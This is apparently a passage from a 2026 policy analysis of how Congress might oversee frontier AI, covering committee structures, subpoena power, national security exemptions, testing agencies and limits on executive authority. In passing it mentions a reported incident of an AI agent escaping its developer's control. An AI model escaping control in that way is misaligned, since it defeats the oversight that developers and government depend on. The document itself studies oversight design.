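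These powers and an expert staff made the committee unusually strong. Its leaders pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and it backed Hyman Rickover, the officer who led the development of nuclear submarines, against skeptics in the Navy. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal concluded in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that it was probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history.

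The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was close to the agency it oversaw, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics accused the committee of sharing the commission's enthusiasm for building reactors. Congress split the commission in 1974 so that a separate body could regulate safety. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills, and Congress abolished the committee later that year.

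The main attraction of this model for AI is that one group of lawmakers could draw on the NSA's tests, the Energy Department's weapons expertise and CAISI's results together. But the early atomic program belonged almost entirely to the government, so the committee could learn most of what it needed from one agency. An AI committee would have to get much of its information from private companies, which could try to influence its members through campaign money.

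House Democrats have already faced this criticism over their AI commission. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* cites a review of campaign records by The Lever, a news site, which found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support from AI investors, executives and political groups. One of the five, Josh Gottheimer, is a former Microsoft executive who owns millions of dollars of the company's stock, though he said an independent manager controls his investments. These ties do not prove that money changed anyone's position. Gottheimer later co-wrote the bill that would make NSA testing compulsory, which many companies would find less convenient than the present system. But a single powerful committee would give the industry fewer people to persuade.

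### Homeland security after the 9/11 Commission

After Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it divided oversight of the department among many committees. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks, reported in 2004 that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended that each chamber have one main committee for homeland security. For intelligence, it suggested either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber that controlled both policy and funding.

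Congress soon reorganized the executive branch by creating the Director of National Intelligence, but it changed its own structure much less. The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in 2005, and the Senate added the subject to an existing committee. Other committees kept oversight of important parts of the department, including the Coast Guard and airport security, which stayed with Senate Commerce. In 2014 the former commissioners reported that the number of committees and subcommittees overseeing the department had risen to 92.

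This history makes a powerful AI committee unlikely. Committee chairs gave up little even after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people and a unanimous report from a respected commission. The 2026 incidents caused far less harm, and some incoming chairs are already resisting.

Overlap also has some value, because one committee may ask what another has neglected. In August 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, led four colleagues in asking the administration to explain its standards for judging frontier models, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If one committee handled the whole subject and was friendly to the administration, it might not have asked for that explanation.

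Gillibrand's two committee seats suggest a more realistic plan. The Senate Intelligence Committee already reserves places for members of four other committees, including Armed Services. A select committee on AI could reserve places for members of Armed Services, Intelligence, Commerce, Banking and Homeland Security. It would investigate and draft proposals, and the existing committees would still decide whether to send them to the floor.

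Such a committee would be weaker than the atomic energy committee, but it could still influence legislation. The House select committee on China cannot send bills to the floor, yet its two leaders introduced the bill that became the 2024 TikTok law. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days after its introduction. An AI committee would also need this kind of cooperation from other committees.

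### Staff and technical advice

Reorganizing committees would not give them more people who understand AI. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were following AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. In November Beyer helped start an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. After an AI incident, the caucus plans to use members' contacts to find out what caused it and advise Congress on a response. A caucus can move quickly, but it depends on companies and agencies to share information voluntarily.

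Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice, and stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO has taken on some of this work. Its October 2026 review of the Pentagon's AI rules gave lawmakers facts the department had not volunteered, including how many of the department's tasks were unfinished. But that count was from April, and developers released several new frontier models before the review came out. The GAO is therefore better at checking whether an agency follows its rules than at judging a model before its release.

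The Government Accountability Office can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Much of the NSA's work could fall in that category.

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but their aides need clearances. A member of the House Science Committee might be allowed to attend a classified briefing on tests of a model's hacking ability but have no aide who could attend. The committee that sets CAISI's budget limits and duties could then know less about the tests than the committees that do the same for the NSA. A small group of cleared technical staff serving several committees would help, and Congress could create one without changing any committee's jurisdiction.

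### Access to information

Jurisdiction does not guarantee that the best-informed committee can question a witness. In early December, House investigators interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an inquiry into how advanced chips might have reached China. The House Intelligence Committee did not take part. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the committee's top Democrat, Jim Himes, who blamed its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford. Himes argued that regular intelligence briefings made the committee's members "uniquely positioned" to question Huang about evasion of export controls. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) cites Democratic sources who said their party was not involved in the decision to exclude the committee.

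Committee chairs also differ in their subpoena power. The chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can issue a subpoena without the minority's consent, and Cruz has sought the same power at Commerce, according to the Future of Life Institute. The chair most able to demand a laboratory's records may therefore lead a committee that knows little about models.

The White House is preparing to resist these demands. On November 16, White House Counsel Will Scharf told agencies to get approval from his office and the legislative affairs office before agreeing to appear before Congress. Four days later, Trump signed the order that requires federal contractors to consult the administration about requests from Congress. Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that the order covers tens of thousands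 of businesses and that companies could lose their contracts and future federal work if they disobey. The White House says the order protects executive privilege, a President's right to keep some deliberations confidential, from "congressional overreach."

Most leading American AI developers do work for the government, so the order could reach them. A company that wanted to keep a Pentagon contract would have a strong reason to let the White House shape its answers about a failed test. The order has less force against a subpoena than against an informal request, but if the administration claimed privilege, the dispute could take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

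Congress has more leverage over a company than over a White House official. A federal statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private business. The administration would also struggle to argue that executive privilege covers a developer's own incident logs, since these are not advice to the President. It would have a stronger privilege claim over emails between the developer and the NSA, so a committee investigating an escaped agent would do well to ask for the logs first.

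## The case for leaving some matters outside legislation

Congress could settle many of these questions by law, but some officials and analysts want it to leave much of the security side of AI to the President and the agencies. A matter can stay "outside legislation" in three ways, and an argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

The most complete version of this approach is to pass no statute and let the President set the rules alone. Trump, for example, used Executive Order 14409 to create a classified benchmark, let the NSA director decide which models to designate, and set up voluntary early access, all without a vote in Congress. The order does not require officials to tell Congress which models the director designates.

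Congress can also leave the details of a statute to an agency. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Defense Department to develop a standard method for assessing AI models but sets no passing score. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a standard written into a statute may soon be out of date and hard to change.

The remaining option is a national security exemption. Congress passes a general law on AI but keeps military or intelligence activity outside it.

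### The wording of national security exemptions

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on the technology, excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exemption is broad enough to cover private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" limits it, so a company that sells one system to both an air force and a hospital must still follow the act when it supplies the hospital.

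Negotiators settled on this clause in the final stages of their talks, according to an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. The analysis also warns that national security is hard to separate from public security. A police unit that uses AI to look for a suspected terrorist might plausibly claim to be protecting either.

The European Union's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion partly on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so the European clause is a weak precedent for an American one.

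The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on private verifiers, has a narrower exemption. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." Developers could also remove national security information from their public reports. A company that supplied a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing its report, provided it gave the report to the Commerce Department by the time it delivered the model.

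Suppose a company sells the same model to the Air Force and to the public. If a spy stole the model's weights, the company would have to report the theft to Commerce within 72 hours, whoever its customers were. But the bill would exempt from its definition of catastrophic risk the danger that an autonomous drone running the model kills 60 people by mistake during a lawful operation. The word "lawful" might not narrow the exemption much, because the main American limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, and an officer can violate a policy without breaking a law.

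An exemption like this is easiest to defend when another statute covers the exempt activity. For autonomous weapons, Congress has so far enacted mostly reporting requirements, so the exemption would leave the Pentagon's own directive as the main safeguard.

### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The Trump administration set out its preferred division of labor in a list of proposals for Congress. Trump had ordered two of his advisers to prepare it in December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Two of the proposals in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) matter most here:

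- Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." It should rely on existing regulators that know their subjects and on standards that industry leads.
- Congress should make sure that the appropriate national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand frontier models and their security implications. The agencies should also make plans to reduce any dangers, in part by consulting developers.

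The second proposal is a single bullet point between bullets on scams targeting older people and grants for small businesses. It does not name an agency, set a deadline or require anything of developers.

These proposals still leave Congress a substantial role. Only Congress can fund technical capacity, and a ban on new rulemaking bodies would still let existing ones write new rules. Under the American AI Security Act, for example, the existing Commerce Department would write rules for compulsory testing. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would fit less well with such a ban. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the draft would move CAISI out of the government's standards institute and give it broad power to issue regulations.

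The White House also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, citing its "key foreign policy and national security implications." If Congress did that and left security rules to the agencies, the President would control nearly all the binding rules on how companies develop frontier models.

### Who wants Congress to hold back

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He opposed a moratorium on AI development, saying "we will lose our edge to China." A day earlier, Trump had posted that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies."

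Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of AI dangers as a "hoax" but wanted the industry to design the first rules. He said Congress "could codify some of them." Senator Josh Hawley was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for voluntary testing. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) says developers can keep bringing their models to CAISI, an arrangement that requires "no new legislation and no novel legal authority."

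The industry is divided. The heads of six leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord, and many AI executives have said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising the technology. How much oversight they would accept is unclear, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Anthropic has gone further than the accord and offered lawmakers its own draft bill.

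These people do not all make the same argument. The strongest combined version has six premises:

1. AI models change faster than Congress can amend a statute.
2. The thresholds and testing methods must stay secret.
3. The people who understand the risks work in the agencies.
4. Military commanders need freedom to act.
5. The government already has enough legal power.
6. Binding rules would slow American developers and help China.

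The conclusion is that Congress should leave the security rules for frontier AI to the President and the agencies.

### The pace of change

The threshold in the FRONTIER Act shows how a number in a statute can go out of date. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. If better methods cut the computing needed to build an equally capable model by two-thirds each year, matching a model that just crosses the threshold today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Companies could then build equally dangerous models that the law would not cover.

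Commerce would have to review the threshold at least every two years, but it could not lower it in response.

This is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of statutes, or at least to let an agency raise or lower them. It is a much weaker reason to have no statute, because Congress can name the danger, choose an agency and require regular updates, none of which depends on the latest model.

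Rules that depend on one President are weak in a different way, because the next President can remove them overnight. Within hours of returning to office, Trump revoked Biden's requirement that companies share safety test results. Loesel notes that, 16 months later, the administration was reportedly considering a review process "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive." Companies had gone from one set of expectations to none and then to another without a vote in Congress. The Atlantic Council concludes that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made." It concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, but says a statute would give courts a clear standard to enforce.

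The administration favors making rules permanent when it agrees with them. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) praised that year's defense bill because it "codifies aspects of over a dozen executive orders and actions" by Trump. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) welcomed similar provisions in the House bill for fiscal 2027.

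Supporters of executive flexibility can fairly reply that a President can correct a mistake in a day, while a bad statute may last for decades because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it. Congress can reduce this danger with an expiry date. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, suggests in Tech Policy Press that repeated failures to report on the testing program could trigger its expiry or a vote on whether to continue it. That would give officials who valued the program a reason to report on time, but it might tempt officials who disliked it to stop reporting so that it would end.

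### Secrecy and the encryption comparison

The test questions and detailed results need protection from both developers and foreign spies. It is less clear that the threshold does.

The government has long published thresholds for encryption, another security technology. De Mooy notes that export rules listed controls by bit length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Bit length is the number of ones and zeros in an encryption key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Under the current American list, controls on one common kind of encryption start above 56 bits. A software company can check the key length in its own product to see whether the rule may apply, but it can't learn from the threshold how the NSA breaks codes.

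The comparison is imperfect because a programmer chooses the length of a key, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it. Computing power is the closest equivalent to key length because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But De Mooy warns that further training can change a model's abilities while using too little computing power to take it over a computing threshold.

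Officials could instead publish a description of the abilities that concern them, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a major operating system without human help. A developer could then test its model and reasonably guess whether the government would want to see it. A foreign spy would learn very little from the description, since any government would worry about that ability. Officials would still use the classified benchmark to settle close cases.

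Developers currently have to guess what the standard is, even when their models are far from the threshold. As the Atlantic Council puts it, "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around." A defender of the present system might answer that a public description of the standard would be too vague to plan around, and that a precise one would reveal too much. That is a real difficulty for models close to the threshold, but most models are not.

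Secrecy can also spread beyond the information that justified it. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI had done that work as a civilian tester, outside the classified benchmark. The public then knew less about ordinary commercial products, and outsiders had fewer ways to check the agencies' judgment. Deeks describes this problem in intelligence work as a "double black box."

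Congress can also legislate on secret matters. It routinely puts secret details in classified annexes, as it does with intelligence budgets. A law could let officials classify a technical finding and still require them to disclose how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. De Mooy recommends that they publish such figures every year.

### Expertise in the agencies

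Few members of Congress could write a test of whether a model can help design viruses. Agencies employ hackers and weapons scientists and can consult the engineers who built the model.

The premise is true, but the agencies may have less capacity than it assumes. The White House's recommendation of "sufficient technical capacity" suggests it was not sure that the agencies already had it. Nat Purser, who directs U.S. policy at a group that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Bullock argues that the government needs to start building expertise now because it cannot do so in a few months once a crisis begins. A program with a legal basis and steady funding would make that easier than a series of temporary task forces.

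Expertise is also more useful to an agency that has the power to write rules. Bullock cites an Illinois law that requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not explicitly let any state agency define them. Since the companies pay their own auditors, the auditors may compete to be the least demanding. In this case, respect for expertise is a reason to pass a federal statute that would let Commerce write minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest.

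Some choices in this area are political rather than technical. Before Trump settled on 30 days of early access to a model, some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). An expert can estimate how much testing fits into each period, but elected officials should decide how much delay the public should accept in return for more testing, and Congress would have to debate that question in the open.

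The same applies to choosing among expert agencies, because a statute can assign work to a department and make neglect easier to spot, but it cannot make the secretary care about the work. Representative Lori Trahan wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public view rather than hidden away in the security agencies, Roll Call reports. Her critics can reply that openness achieves little if the department has no interest in the job. Bullock, who supports a role for Commerce, admits that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns.

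### Commanders' discretion

A captain should not have to wait for Congress while missiles approach. Administrations have used this concern to oppose a wide range of limits. In September 2025, for example, the White House (2025) objected that restrictions on managing personnel and equipment in Europe "impermissibly limit flexibility" and intrude on the President's role as Commander in Chief.

A general rule on AI weapons would take away less discretion than this language suggests. The Pentagon already requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgment. If Congress enacted the same words, commanders in the field would have as much discretion as they do now, but the defense secretary could no longer weaken the standard by rewriting a directive.

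Supporters of laws limiting military AI have tried to keep those laws out of battlefield decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told the armed services committees that its proposed limit on lethal decisions was "not meant to take away from a commander's authority." O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate defense bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also recommends legislating through the annual defense bill.

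Even so, commanders have some reason to worry that fear of an investigation could make officers hesitate when they should act. An officer who breaks a Pentagon policy can argue with the Pentagon, but one who breaks a statute may be investigated. A waiver for urgent need would address much of this concern. A rule that dictated when to fire or what to fire at would be harder to justify.

The premise also applies only to people who command troops. The President's constitutional position is much weaker when the Commerce Secretary decides, outside any battle, whether a company may sell a chatbot.

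### Whether existing powers are enough

Trump's claim that the government already has great power over AI companies is partly correct. In Executive Order 14409, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That required no new law, because Congress had already outlawed identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Loesel is also right that CAISI can test a model without a new statute if the developer agrees.

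But the events of 2026 exposed gaps and excesses in the government's powers. Officials could not require a company to report an escaped AI agent or let a government tester examine the agent, yet Commerce could use export controls to force Fable 5 off the market in an evening. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but objects that officials improvised with "potentially legally questionable authorities" and gave the company no due process.

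Some opponents of heavy regulation now want a statute. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* urges Congress to curb executive power over AI. It recommends naming the responsible agency, setting a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, and requiring officials to defend a shutdown before a judge.

The best answer to Cato is that Congress rarely passes exactly the law its members intend. A bill that begins as a limit on the President could emerge from negotiations as a new power with weak safeguards. That risk is a reason to read the bill closely before voting for it. But without a statute, officials keep the disputed power they used in June, and no law written for AI limits how they use it.

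### Competition with China

Johnson's warning about China concerned a moratorium, the case where it is strongest. If American companies stopped development while Chinese companies continued, the American lead would shrink. But most of the bills in Congress would not stop development. A duty to notify Congress of an order would not delay a product. A compulsory review of 30 or 60 days would cause some delay, which would matter more if the American lead were only a few months.

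Binding rules can also work against China. In the defense act for fiscal 2019, Congress effectively barred the government from using certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 act bans some foreign AI products, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Requiring laboratories to protect their model weights would make it harder for Chinese spies to copy American work. Johnson himself supports new limits on chip exports, so he accepts at least some binding rules on technology companies.

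Loesel treats China as a warning about government review of AI. The Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and AI services to undergo security assessments in 2023. Over time, regulators withheld approval until a model also met their political standards, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel fears that an American review could change in the same way, with a later administration demanding to know why a model disagrees with federal policy.

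This is a serious objection to giving officials control over releases, but it applies at least as strongly when they have that control without a statute. Loesel wrote in May, before Commerce withdrew Fable 5 and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Voluntary testing did not prevent either. A statute that listed the permitted reasons for blocking a model and let the company challenge the decision in court would offer better protection against political demands.

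### Sorting six decisions

The premises apply very unevenly to particular decisions. The table shows where each decision fits best.

| Decision | Best place for it | What the executive should still decide | Premises that carry weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of testing agency | Statute | Which specialists to borrow for a test | Expertise, in part |
| The benchmark itself | Delegation | Test questions and exact passing score | Pace of change, secrecy, expertise |
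| Power to block a release | Statute | Whether a particular model meets the legal standard | Expertise and secrecy, for the evidence; China, for delays |
| Notice to Congress | Statute | Which details to classify | Secrecy, in part |
| Targeting rules | Statute for the basic standard, delegation for technical methods | Individual targets and the timing of attacks | Commanders' discretion, pace of change |
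| Budget | Statute | Spending within the limits Congress sets | Secrecy, for some amounts |

The choice of testing agency does not need to change with each new model, and announcing it reveals no secrets. The need for expertise rules out some agencies but leaves several. Congress could put CAISI in charge and require the NSA and the Energy Department to lend it specialists. This would fit the White House's recommendation against a new rulemaking body, since CAISI already exists and could run tests without issuing regulations.

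The benchmark is the matter best left to an agency, because testers may need to replace questions within days and keep the new ones secret. Congress could require tests for both biological and cyber dangers, a public description of the relevant abilities and a yearly update. It should avoid instructions as vague as some in section 1533, which calls for "governance structures" without defining them. But that section also requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone, which is a useful way to check on an agency with wide discretion.

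A power to block a release needs more detail in the statute, since officials could use it to punish a company or extract favors. The FRONTIER Act sets out a fairly thorough procedure. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days, followed by a final order of 90 days. Each renewal would require a new written finding that the danger was still imminent. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

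That last provision would limit the President more than any other part of the bill, but an official could get around it by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the model. Lutnick's June letter relied partly on that danger. The company would then have to persuade a court that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

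The FRONTIER Act also provides less judicial review than Cato wants. No judge could review a provisional order before the final one unless the company raised a constitutional claim. Commerce could therefore keep a model off the market for more than twice as long as it did with Fable 5 without defending the decision in court. A better compromise would let the Secretary act at once in an emergency but require a judge's approval within a week or two, and the evidence could stay sealed.

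Notice to Congress belongs in a statute because an administration could otherwise choose not to give it. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce three days to send an order to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary Committee in each chamber. The list omits the intelligence and armed services committees, whose members are most likely to understand a classified finding about hacking. The Atlantic Council's plan would include the intelligence committees.

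Targeting is the only one of the six decisions in which commanders' discretion matters much, and even there it covers only part of the decision. Congress can set the basic requirements for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon decides how to test a sensor or what an operator's screen should show. Commanders should choose individual targets during operations, within the laws of war.

The Constitution settles most of the budget question, because officials cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress must still decide how closely to direct the spending. It could give CAISI or the NSA a fixed sum for testing and let the agency divide it among cyber, biological and other work as the risks change. Congress could also keep sensitive amounts classified.
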